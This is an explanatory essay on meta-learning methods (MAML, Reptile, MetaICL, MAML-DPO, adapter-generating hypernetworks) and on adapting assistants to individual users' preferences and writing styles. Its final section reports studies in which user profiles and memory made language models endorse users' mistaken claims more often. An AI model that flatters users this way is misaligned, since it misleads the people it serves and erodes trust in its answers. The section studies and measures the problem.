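Suppose a model has a single weight, θ. Task A has the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and task B has the loss 4(θ − 10)²/2, which is lowest at 10. The inner step size is 0.2.

Joint training finds the weight with the lowest total loss before any adaptation. B's loss is four times as steep, so this weight is most of the way towards 10. The gradients cancel when θ + 4(θ − 10) = 0, which gives θ = 8.

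MAML minimises the total loss after one step. A's gradient is θ, so the step takes the weight to 0.8θ and leaves a loss of 0.32θ². B's gradient is 4(θ − 10), so the step removes 80% of the distance to 10 and leaves a loss of 0.08(θ − 10)². The sum is lowest when 0.64θ + 0.16(θ − 10) = 0, which gives θ = 2.

| Training | Start | Total loss before the step | A after the step | B after the step | Total after the step |
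|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 8 | 40 | 20.48 | 0.32 | 20.8 |
| MAML | 2 | 130 | 1.28 | 5.12 | 6.4 |

B's steeper loss makes it dominate joint training, but it also makes B quick to learn. One step covers 80% of the distance to B's best weight but only 20% of the distance to A's, so it is better to start near A and use the step to move towards B. Before adaptation, the loss at MAML's starting point is more than three times the loss at joint training's, so anyone who tested the two models without adapting them would pick the wrong one.

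Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, proved a general version of this for linear regression. They call a task hard if training approaches its solution slowly, and showed that joint training favours easy tasks while MAML favours hard ones. If A and B were equally steep, both methods would start at 5 and MAML would have no advantage.

### Second derivatives and how to avoid them

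The outer update needs the gradient of the query loss with respect to the original weights, although that loss depends on the adapted ones. By the chain rule, with one inner step, this gradient is

(I − αH) · ∇L_query(θ′)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged, and H is the Hessian of the support loss, the matrix of all its second derivatives. Its entries measure how the gradient for each weight changes when any weight moves. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries.

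Software never writes this matrix out, because it needs only the product of H with one vector, but computing that product still takes an additional backward pass through the network. Memory is the bigger problem, because the usual implementation stores the intermediate results of every inner step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, made the calculation more efficient without changing the answer. Because the Hessian is symmetric, they could calculate one of the two layers of derivatives in a forward direction, which doesn't require storing those results. In a representative set-up at Google DeepMind, this cut the memory for intermediate results by up to 95% and the running time by 25%.

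First-order MAML is a cruder solution that drops the factor (I − αH) and uses ∇L_query(θ′) alone. In the one-weight case, the missing factor is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Without it, training settles at θ = 5 with a total loss of 10. That weight is about halfway between the two starting points, but the loss is much closer to MAML's. Longer training would not move θ to 2. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes this bias as irreducible.

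The bias has often done little harm on real networks. Finn and colleagues tested full MAML and the first-order version on recognising five new kinds of object. With one picture of each kind, full MAML got 48.7% right and the first-order version got 48.1%. With five pictures of each, both got 63%. The first-order version also sped up network computation by about a third. Finn and colleagues suggest that their networks are almost linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives close to zero.

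Nichol and colleagues offer another explanation by splitting the average MAML gradient into two parts when steps are small. One part lowers the joint loss, and the other aligns gradients from different batches of the same task, so that learning from one batch also helps with the next. With one inner step, first-order MAML keeps all of the first part and half of the second.

They also introduced Reptile, which is simpler still. It trains on one task for several steps, reaching weights θ̃, and then moves the starting weights a fraction of the way there:

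θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

Reptile needs no separate query set. With one inner step it is identical to joint training, so in the one-weight case it starts at 8. With two inner steps it starts at about 7.3, and the starting point approaches 5 as the number of steps grows.

### In what sense pretraining is meta-learning

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's pretraining to MAML's training on many tasks. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) describes in-context learning more exactly, as meta-learning reduced to ordinary supervised training. A network trains on many different sequences of questions and answers, predicting the last answer in each. Its weights come to encode a procedure for making that prediction from the earlier pairs, without anyone specifying the procedure.

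Predicting ordinary text has the same structure. For each token, the earlier part of the document acts as a support set and the token as a one-item query set. Each document is a small task, although nobody chose the tasks or checked that the early lines help predict the later ones. A model can also predict much text just by copying, as induction heads do. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) uses an artificial training problem designed to prevent this. Labels change at random from task to task, and the item in the question may be missing from the examples, so the network has to infer which task it has been given.

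Pretraining rewards a model for adapting to its prompt, but not for adapting quickly through gradient steps. Nichol and colleagues point out that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee a good starting point for fine-tuning. This may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B needed thousands of fine-tuning examples to match its performance with a few dozen examples in the prompt.

### MetaICL and instruction tuning

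Pretraining gives a model practice at in-context learning only by chance. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained a model for it deliberately. They took GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million weights, and trained it further on prompts laid out exactly like few-shot prompts. Each prompt joined 17 examples from one training task, without any instruction, and the loss was computed only on the output of the 17th. With the company's three demonstrations, such a prompt would show the replies about rice and rent and train the model on the reply about the novel. Test-time training uses a similar layout, but only for the task at hand.

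The team drew on 142 datasets and never tested on a task used in training. They also tried a reversed version, which judges each possible answer by how probable it makes the question. The table gives average scores out of 100 with 16 examples in the prompt.

| Training tasks → test tasks | Ordinary GPT-2 | MetaICL | Ordinary GPT-2, reversed | MetaICL, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 38.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 |
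| Classification → new classification tasks | 37.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 50.7 |
| Question answering → new question answering | 40.1 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 44.9 |
| Other tasks → classification | 37.4 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Other tasks → question answering | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Other tasks → whether one sentence implies another | 34.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Other tasks → whether two sentences mean the same | 33.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 |

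Meta-training added about five or six points to the plain version's score when the training tasks were mixed or resembled the test tasks. In the last four rows, where neither was true, it added 15 points once, and the other three times it either added almost nothing or lowered the score. The reversed version gained in every row. It also beat an ordinary GPT-J, which is nearly eight times its size, in three of the seven settings and came within a point of it in two more. The extra training took four and a half hours on eight GPUs.

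Min and colleagues note that MetaICL with no examples in the prompt is multi-task training. Instruction tuning is also multi-task training, but with a written instruction in place of the examples. MetaICL and instruction tuning both train a model, across many tasks, to work out the task from its prompt and do it. Since every assistant now goes through instruction tuning on a very wide range of requests, a separate round of MetaICL would probably add much less. One of their comparisons supports this. On 12 tasks, adding a written instruction to the prompt raised ordinary GPT-2's score from 34.5 to 45.2, while meta-training without instructions raised it only to 40.4.

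Instruction tuning may not provide all the benefits of meta-training. The best score in that comparison, 46.9, came from the reversed version of MetaICL with instructions, so the two kinds of training complemented each other. The experiments with PaLM also showed that instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels. A firm that needs demonstrations to override a model's learned behaviour may therefore still benefit from training in which only the examples indicate the task.

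### Each language as a task

MetaICL used tasks with right answers. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) applied MAML to preferences, which are closer to steering. Developers commonly train assistants on pairs of replies to the same prompt x, where a judge preferred reply y_w to reply y_l. Only a few languages have many such pairs, so the team treated each language as a task and aimed to adapt a model to a new language from 100 pairs.

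They built two versions. MAML-RLHF adapts a reward model, a separate model that gives each reply a score r, and then uses it to train the language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from the assumption that

Pr(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same S-shaped curve as in the belief-dynamics formula. MAML-DPO skips the reward model and adapts the language model itself, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the same formula but defines the score as

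r(x, y) = β · log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, and π_ref is the probability it assigned before this training. The score rises when the model assigns the reply a higher probability than it did before.

The main experiments used five Romance languages (French, Italian, Spanish, Catalan and Romanian). When one of these was the target, the team meta-trained on the other four. They also adapted models trained on Romance languages to five unrelated or distantly related languages. They compared MAML-DPO with DPO on the 100 target pairs alone, and with multi-task training, which used the same multilingual data but left out the inner update. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the adapted model's reply higher than that of the original model, Gemma 3 270M.

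| Target language | DPO on 100 pairs | Multi-task, then 100 pairs | MAML-DPO, then 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 53.8% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| Catalan | 63.5% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| Romanian | 51.6% | 59.5% | 79.8% |
| Arabic | 53.7% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Slovak | 64.0% | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| Indonesian | 49.0% | 63.6% | 76.9% |
| Malayalam | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.0% |
| Kannada | 59.3% | 57.4% | 78.4% |

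The comparison with multi-task training is the fairest one, because it isolates the inner update. MAML-DPO beat multi-task training by less than a point in French and Catalan but by between 8 and 21 points in the other six languages. The paper's headline gain of 33.4 points comes from Indonesian, where MAML-RLHF scored 82.1% and ordinary RLHF scored 48.7%. On Slovak, MAML-RLHF scored 77.3% and ordinary RLHF scored 76.2%, a difference well within the noise.

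A 270-million-weight model is tiny, and MAML-DPO's advantage was smaller on a larger one. With BLOOM, which has 7.1 billion weights, MAML-DPO beat multi-task training by 1.4 points in French, 2.3 in Catalan and 4.6 in Romanian. With 40,000 target pairs instead of 100, multi-task training beat MAML-DPO by two to three points in all three languages. This is to be expected from a method that optimises the starting weights, since they matter less the more training changes them.

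Win rates against an untrained model are also a poor measure of absolute quality. When asked in Romanian for three marketing strategies, the original Gemma answered in English and mostly with questions. The MAML-DPO version answered largely in Romanian and mentioned newsletters and customer conversion, but its text was repetitive and full of malformed words. The evaluation relied on reward models throughout, and a reward model can prefer such a reply even if no Romanian speaker would want to read it.

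Lin and colleagues limited training time and memory by using the first-order approximation. Training BLOOM with MAML-DPO took 23 hours on one processor, the same as multi-task training, and used about 7% more memory. Adapting the model to a new language then took half an hour.

They also proved a guarantee for a simplified setting, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. If φ* is the ideal starting point and φ̂ the one that training finds, then

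expected distance between φ* and φ̂ ≤ 2ασ/m

In this formula σ measures how much the gradients differ from one language to another, and m measures how sharply the meta-training loss curves upwards around its minimum. Training gets close to the best starting point when the languages' gradients are similar. A similar result holds for MAML-DPO. Neither proof covers a neural network that learns its own features. The bound may also be very loose, because m shrinks exponentially as the allowed size of the reward weights grows. Beating multi-task training also requires, roughly, that MAML's correction moves the starting point towards the average of the languages' separate optima. This holds in the one-weight case, where the correction moves the starting point from 8 towards the midpoint at 5, and then past it.

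### Networks that write an adapter

MAML still needs a short training run, called the inner update, for each new task. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, replaces that run with a single forward pass. It takes in a few examples or a written description of the task and produces an adapter for a model whose own weights stay fixed. Developers train the hypernetwork over many tasks by loading each generated adapter into the model, measuring the loss, and passing the gradient back through the adapter to the hypernetwork. *Parametric Skills* (2026) trains its hypernetwork this way.

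The adapter has to be small. If a matrix of weights has d_out rows and d_in columns, writing a full update means producing d_out · d_in numbers. A LoRA adapter instead writes the update as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = B · A

B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, where r is the rank. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that the network produces only r(d_in + d_out) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 instead of nearly 17 million. But a large model has hundreds of such matrices, and *SHINE* (2026) still lists the size of the output among the main difficulties, along with translating the meaning of a text into precise weight changes.

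The best-known example is Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *PRISP* (2026), the hypernetwork turns a plain-language description of a task into adapters for a set of layers, without gradient-based training on that task. A firm with many clients could then type "answers first, admits ignorance, never flatters" and load the resulting adapters. *vSFT* (2026) notes that people can store and edit the adapter as text and generate the weights only when they need them.

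Since then researchers have mostly used the idea to store information or skills. Doc-to-LoRA (2026) turns documents into adapters, and Parametric Skills does the same with written instructions for software engineering. LatentSkill (2026) generates adapters for the skills of AI agents and studies how scaling an adapter up or down controls behaviour, as with a steering vector. In vSFT, a supervisor criticises an agent in words and a hypernetwork converts each criticism into an update. There is much less evidence on using the idea to change tone or candour.

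In *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, Fehr and Torr (2026) tested a hypernetwork that generates all the weights of a small model from three examples. The tasks are puzzles in which a rule changes a row of coloured cells, for instance by flipping it. A model with only 2,400 weights solved 98.9% of the puzzles when trained on a single rule. A model of the same size trained on all 14 rules solved 74.0%, even though its input specified which rule to apply. This makes generating a specialist model on demand attractive, because a small model can carry out one rule far better than it can store 14.

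The specialists that the hypernetwork generated could solve new puzzles with familiar rules, but they generalised only partly to new combinations of rules. They generalised better when the hypernetwork had to infer the rule from the examples than when it was also given the rule's identity. A network given the rule's identity can look up a known answer, which doesn't help with a rule that wasn't in its training data.

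### How far the training tasks reach

All these methods prepare a model for tasks like those it trained on. If the firm's first forty clients all wanted cheerful assistants, training on their examples would teach the model to distinguish kinds of cheerfulness. Three examples from a client who wanted a blunt assistant might then steer the model less than they would have before that training.

Min and colleagues tested this most directly by training MetaICL on either 13 varied tasks or 13 that covered only sentiment, topics and hate speech, then testing it on the same 26 new tasks. The varied set raised the plain version's score from 38.2 to 45.6, while the narrow set raised it only to 38.8. Since the sets were the same size, nearly all of this benefit came from variety. The reversed version depended on variety much less, scoring 47.2 with the varied set and 45.3 with the narrow one.

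Lin and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They adapted BLOOM to French after meta-training on three groups of languages. The first group was Romance languages, the second was Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, and the third was Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. The win rates overlapped, and the second group had the highest average. But the preference data for all these languages derive from a single English collection of instructions, so a good reply in Hindi probably has much the same qualities as a good reply in French. The experiment therefore can't show that training on one set of values would prepare a model for another.

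The team's out-of-distribution tests measure whether adaptation damages other abilities, not whether the model can adapt to an unfamiliar kind of task. After training on 10,000 pairs, BLOOM with MAML-DPO beat the original model on 16 of 18 measures of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Ordinary DPO beat the original on 10. The small Gemma model, trained with MAML-RLHF on 40,000 Romanian pairs, scored below its original version on five of six measures, by up to three points. These results suggest that MAML-DPO did no general harm.

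Variety among tasks hurts MAML in particular, because it has to find one starting point for all of them. Suppose the one-weight case had two slow tasks with their best weights at −20 and 20, in place of task A at 0. The total loss after one step would then be 263 with MAML and 285 with joint training, an improvement of 8% instead of 69%. No single starting point is near both best weights, and one small step can't cover the distance. Collins and colleagues' theory also predicts that MAML gains most when the hard tasks have similar solutions. Variety may affect in-context learning less, because the prompt can select among many procedures that the weights already hold.

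To test whether meta-training will help with unusual clients, the firm should therefore hold out entire tasks, and entire kinds of task, instead of a random sample of examples. It could leave out every client with a blunt style, train on the rest, and then adapt to each blunt client from three examples. It should compare the result with joint training on the same data, as Lin and colleagues did, and with putting the same three examples in an ordinary prompt. The prompt takes almost no effort to try, and a pretrained, instruction-tuned model has already been trained on more tasks than any one firm can collect.

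## How to adapt a model to one person's preferences

Users of the same assistant want different things. One novelist likes blunt criticism, while another wants to hear first what works. New users can reveal their preferences by picking the reply they prefer from each of a few pairs, but ten or twenty choices are too few to train a separate model for each user. Researchers have therefore turned to meta-learning.

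### What a shared score leaves out

Most reward models rely on the preference formula from the previous section, known as the Bradley–Terry model. With r⁺ for the score of the preferred reply and r⁻ for that of the other one, it is

Pr(choice) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻) = e^(r⁺) / (e^(r⁺) + e^(r⁻))

Training adjusts the scores to minimise the sum of −log Pr(choice) over all comparisons. Pr(choice) depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it.

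Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train a single reward model on them. Suppose 60% of users prefer a blunt reply to a weak poem and 40% prefer a gentle one. The best-fitting difference in scores is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which correctly reflects the split in the population. But the model then ranks the blunt reply higher for everyone, so it is always wrong about the same 40% of users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a systematic bias towards the majority.

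### Meta Reward Modeling

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Adapts to Any*, builds each user's score from parts that all users share:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ · φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_K · φ_K(x, y)

The functions φ₁ to φ_K are base rewards, which score a reply y to a prompt x the same way for everyone. The weights wᵢ are specific to user i. Two base rewards were enough, so adapting to a new user means finding only two weights.

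Training follows MAML, with each user as a task. The inner update starts from shared initial weights w₀ and adjusts only the user's weights. The outer update changes both w₀ and the base rewards.

An ordinary average over users would let the model neglect people with unusual tastes. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each user's loss after adaptation, Lᵢ, by a factor that grows with the loss:

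weighted loss = σ((Lᵢ − τ) / γ) · Lᵢ

The threshold τ separates the harder half of the users in a batch from the easier half, and γ sets how sharply the factor changes with loss. With the paper's γ of 0.5, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a factor of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Dropping the easier users entirely worked less well.

### One update by hand

Let d be the preferred reply's base rewards minus those of the other reply, and p the probability that the model gave to the user's actual choice. One gradient step of size α on the Bradley–Terry loss is

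new w = w + α · (1 − p) · d

Suppose φ₁ measures plainness and φ₂ measures warmth. (Real base rewards have no such labels, because training determines what they measure.) The starting weights are (0.5, 0.5), and a new user picks the blunt reply, for which d is (2, −1). The difference in scores is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so p, the predicted probability of that choice, is 0.62. With a step size of 1, the update adds 0.38 × (2, −1), which gives weights of about (1.26, 0.12). For the same pair, the difference in scores is now 2.39, and p rises to 0.92.

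Now suppose the user usually likes blunt replies, but the only recorded comparison was about a dead pet, and the user chose the warmer reply. Then d is (−2, 1) and p is 0.38, so the update adds 0.62 × (−2, 1) and the weights become (−0.74, 1.12). For the ordinary pair, the model now predicts only a 7% chance that the user will choose the blunt reply. The misleading comparison also moved the weights further than the typical one did, because the update is largest when the choice is least expected.

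More comparisons reduce the risk that one atypical choice misleads the model. If nine of ten choices are typical and one is not, a single step along their average gradient gives the typical choice a probability of 0.87. Smaller steps also help, and Cai and colleagues used step sizes of 0.001 and 0.005. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead uses a network to infer a probability distribution over the new user's weights, without any gradient steps. The distribution can stay wide when there is little evidence, which represents uncertainty that a single pair of weights can't.

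### How much the weights help

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on two datasets of real people's choices. PRISM contains conversations with language models, and they kept 1,287 users with about six conversations each. Reddit TLDR contains choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, with about 3,750 comparisons from each of 40 users. They trained on half of the users and adapted to the other half, using about three conversations from each new PRISM user and 50 comparisons from each new Reddit user.

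The table shows how often each method predicted a new user's choice, averaged over 20 random splits. The two Reddit columns differ in how many comparisons each training user supplied.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per training user | Reddit, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared Bradley–Terry model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| GPO (a network that reads past choices) | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
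| LoRe (weights per user, no meta-learning) | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe (a written persona, fine-tuned) | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| MRM | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

MRM scored highest in every column, but it beat the shared model by only one to two percentage points. On PRISM, most of the other personalised methods did no better than the shared model.

One version of MRM averaged 64.9% accuracy on new PRISM users, but only 37.9% for the lowest-scoring 10%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for that group was 37.2% without the extra weight on hard users and 36.1% without meta-learning.

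Some of this shortfall is probably chance. If every user had ten test comparisons and the model's true accuracy were 65% for all, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. So we can't tell from this figure how many people MRM really serves badly, though the comparison between versions suggests that the extra weight helps a little.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, tested MRM independently on four datasets. The next table gives accuracy for new users.

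| Dataset | Shared model | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 89.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| Reddit TLDR (real users) | 64.3% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 78.1% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 81.0% |

On Reddit, MRM scored almost the same as in the original study, but its lead over the shared model was three times as large because the shared model did worse. On Chatbot Arena, where each new user supplied 12 comparisons of ordinary chatbot replies, MRM showed no gain.

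Xu and colleagues' PerSPL also learns from replies that nobody has compared. For each user, it estimates which of these replies the person would like and trains on its confident guesses. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure. A model could score one pair 101 and 100 and another pair 1 and 0, and a single threshold would then accept both replies in the first pair. PerSPL prevents this by pulling the average score of each pair towards zero.

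The gains from personalisation may be small partly because people agree about so much. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model write two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that met the asker's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Reward models that received no information about the asker still picked the fitting answer well over half the time, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% in one subject area. Human raters also scored the fitting answers somewhat higher on general helpfulness, so a model could do fairly well by choosing the more helpful answer.

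Cai and colleagues tested how well MRM predicts people's choices, but not whether it improves the text that an assistant writes. A company could use a personal score to pick the best of several drafts, but it would need to ask users whether they prefer the result.

### FSPO: training a model to use past choices

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the assistant itself to a new user without changing its weights. It first trains the model on many users to make good use of past choices in the prompt, then puts the new user's choices there. The method resembles MetaICL, except that each user is a task and the examples are comparisons instead of question-and-answer pairs.

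During training, the program computes the loss on one further comparison by the same user. Let h measure how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred reply than that of the other one. The version of FSPO that did best uses the loss

(h − 1/(2β))²

This loss is lowest when the margin h reaches a fixed target, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps rewarding a larger margin.

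Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so eight of them can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user. The model needs data from many people to learn what those choices usually indicate. Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million comparisons, including some from 1,500 invented people who varied in age, sex and location.

The invented people had to be consistent. An early description might not mention diet, so the model that labelled the comparisons would choose a vegan cake in one and a steakhouse in another. When a description didn't settle a choice, the program picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would lead the model to give the same answer next time.

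The next table shows how often GPT-4o, given the description of the invented person, chose each method's reply over that of the original Llama 3.2 3B. Both the questions and the people were new to the model.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Past choices in an ordinary prompt | 63.2% |
| Training on everyone's choices, no personalisation | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
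| Original model, given the true description | 90.9% |

The fairest baseline for FSPO is the unpersonalised model in the second row, since both had preference training. Personalisation raised the win rate by about ten points over that baseline. FSPO's win rate was 65.7% with one comparison, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, so with four or fewer comparisons it did no better than the unpersonalised model.

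A model that first writes a description of the user scores close to what it would if given the user's true profile, and the user can check the description. One description of an invented travel blogger correctly mentioned personal growth and new experiences, but added that she valued these over material wealth, although long-term financial security mattered to her according to her true profile. A real user could correct that sentence more easily than a pair of weights.

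Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on 50 real people, who first made some choices and then compared replies to 11 new questions. Participants preferred FSPO's replies to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72.3% of the time. Training on invented people can therefore produce replies that real people like, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from personalisation, because the study had no comparison with the unpersonalised preference-trained model. Showing participants some replies adapted to a stranger's choices would have tested this directly.

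### The same choices in an ordinary prompt

Plain prompting is the natural alternative to FSPO, because anyone can paste a user's past choices into a prompt. On the invented people, it won 63.2% of comparisons, 19 points less than FSPO with the same information. The gap was much smaller in a task where users differed only in an obvious trait, their level of education (from elementary school to expert). Prompting won 92.4% of those comparisons and FSPO won 97.8%.

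Prompting a model with a user's past comparisons may fall short because the model has to work out which reply in each pair the user liked, not just what the replies were about. Wang and colleagues tested this on small reward models they had trained to use such comparisons. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the history described a person with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

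The models did use the history. On one dataset, including it raised a Qwen model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. But accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%, so the model had probably learned to recognise particular histories instead of the preferences in them.

MRM did much better on that dataset, at 70%, though on another the two methods were within about two points of each other. Wang and colleagues propose a third method, which writes each comparison directly into a matrix of weights:

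new W = W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the activations at the end of the chosen and rejected replies, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η is the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, and in tests it changed 78% of the correct predictions. The method had the highest accuracy on all three datasets.

These models had at most about a billion parameters, and the users were simulated. A leading assistant may interpret a list of a user's choices far better. A company can test this by swapping the preferred and rejected labels in its own prompt. If the model's replies stay the same, it is not responding to the user's preferences.

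### Imitating how a person writes

Many people would rather paste in a few old emails than compare replies. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model can imitate someone's style from such samples, using writing by 400 ordinary authors. The model received five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the author's style. Separate software then judged whether the result and the original had the same author. The table shows how often Gemini 2.0 Flash passed this test.

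| Kind of writing | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93.9% | 97.4% |
| Work emails | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Reddit posts | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| Blogs | 10.4% | 21.3% |

The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, because the model did nearly as well without any samples. An article's subject or the conventions of news writing may have been enough to pass the software's check. Samples helped more with emails, Reddit posts and blogs, but four out of five blog imitations still failed.

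Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. For emails, an author-identification program included the right person in its top five guesses 69% of the time with random samples and 36% with same-topic samples. Varied samples probably make it easier to separate a person's habits from the vocabulary of one subject.

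Newer models still often fail to imitate a person's style from a few examples. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. Each model was given three reviews by one reviewer and asked for a review of a different kind of product. By a measure of stylistic distance, Gemini 3 Pro passed as the author 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and GPT-5.2 never. Detailed advice on what to imitate made little difference.

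Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With the simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly, compared with 58 matches between the authors' own sets of reviews. Instructing it not to copy reduced the number only to 690. Tests of house-style imitation should therefore check for copied sentences as well as resemblance.

Fine-tuning works better than prompting when there is enough text. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers strongly preferred human imitations of acclaimed authors to a prompted model's, but they preferred the model's after it was fine-tuned. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar reversal after fine-tuning ChatGPT on an author's complete works. AI-text detectors flagged 97% of the prompted imitations and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Few people have written that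 much, so this method doesn't help someone who can supply only five emails.

### Does personalisation reward flattery?

A model adapted to one person may learn that the person likes agreement. If a user keeps choosing replies that endorse mistaken claims, the Bradley–Terry update will raise the weight on endorsement just as it raised the weight on plainness. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a user's biases. Singh and colleagues warn of echo chambers, so they left personal values out of their main experiments and used questions on subjects such as travel.

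Some agreement is appropriate, however, such as accepting a true claim or giving short answers to a user who asks for them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement, each from an invented person, and tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person.

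A profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the increase came from the profile matching the user. The test messages were designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

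Past conversations had a smaller effect than the profile. A long conversation with an invented person raised the rate by about two points, even when someone else was now asking the question. A conversation of the same length about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. Placing that technical conversation between the profile and the question cut the profile's effect from 7 points to 4.

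Other studies broadly agree. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that assistants with a memory of the user wrote in a more deferential and agreeable way. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout, and found that user context did not increase flattery in GPT-5.1.

It is less clear that people's choices teach flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human comparisons and found that people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this preference concerned true claims. On mistaken moral claims, people on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, but those in Community Alignment, a survey across five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. An average user's choices may therefore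 do little harm, but those of a user who dislikes contradiction could do much more.

None of these experiments used MRM or FSPO, so nobody has measured how much more a model would flatter a person after adapting to a few of their comparisons. The profile results are the closest evidence, and they suggest that the risk depends heavily on the model.

The best reply to the objection is that a company can personalise some qualities and hold others fixed. It could write the score as

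r(x, y) = r_shared(x, y) + wᵢ₁ · φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ · φ₂(x, y)

where r_shared covers accuracy and safety for everyone, and the personal weights affect only matters such as length and warmth. Cai and colleagues suggest something similar for safety, but MRM doesn't enforce it. The company would have to define the personal qualities itself, because base rewards learned from choices could include agreement. It would also have to limit the personal weights, or a large enough liking for warmth could outweigh an error of fact.

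A company that uses written profiles can leave them out when a question calls for factual correction, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. It can also write profiles that describe the style of answer a user wants without recording the user's opinions. It should test the result by asking the assistant about the same false claims with no profile, with the user's profile and with a stranger's. If the assistant corrects fewer claims with the user's profile than in the other two cases, the profile is affecting more than style.
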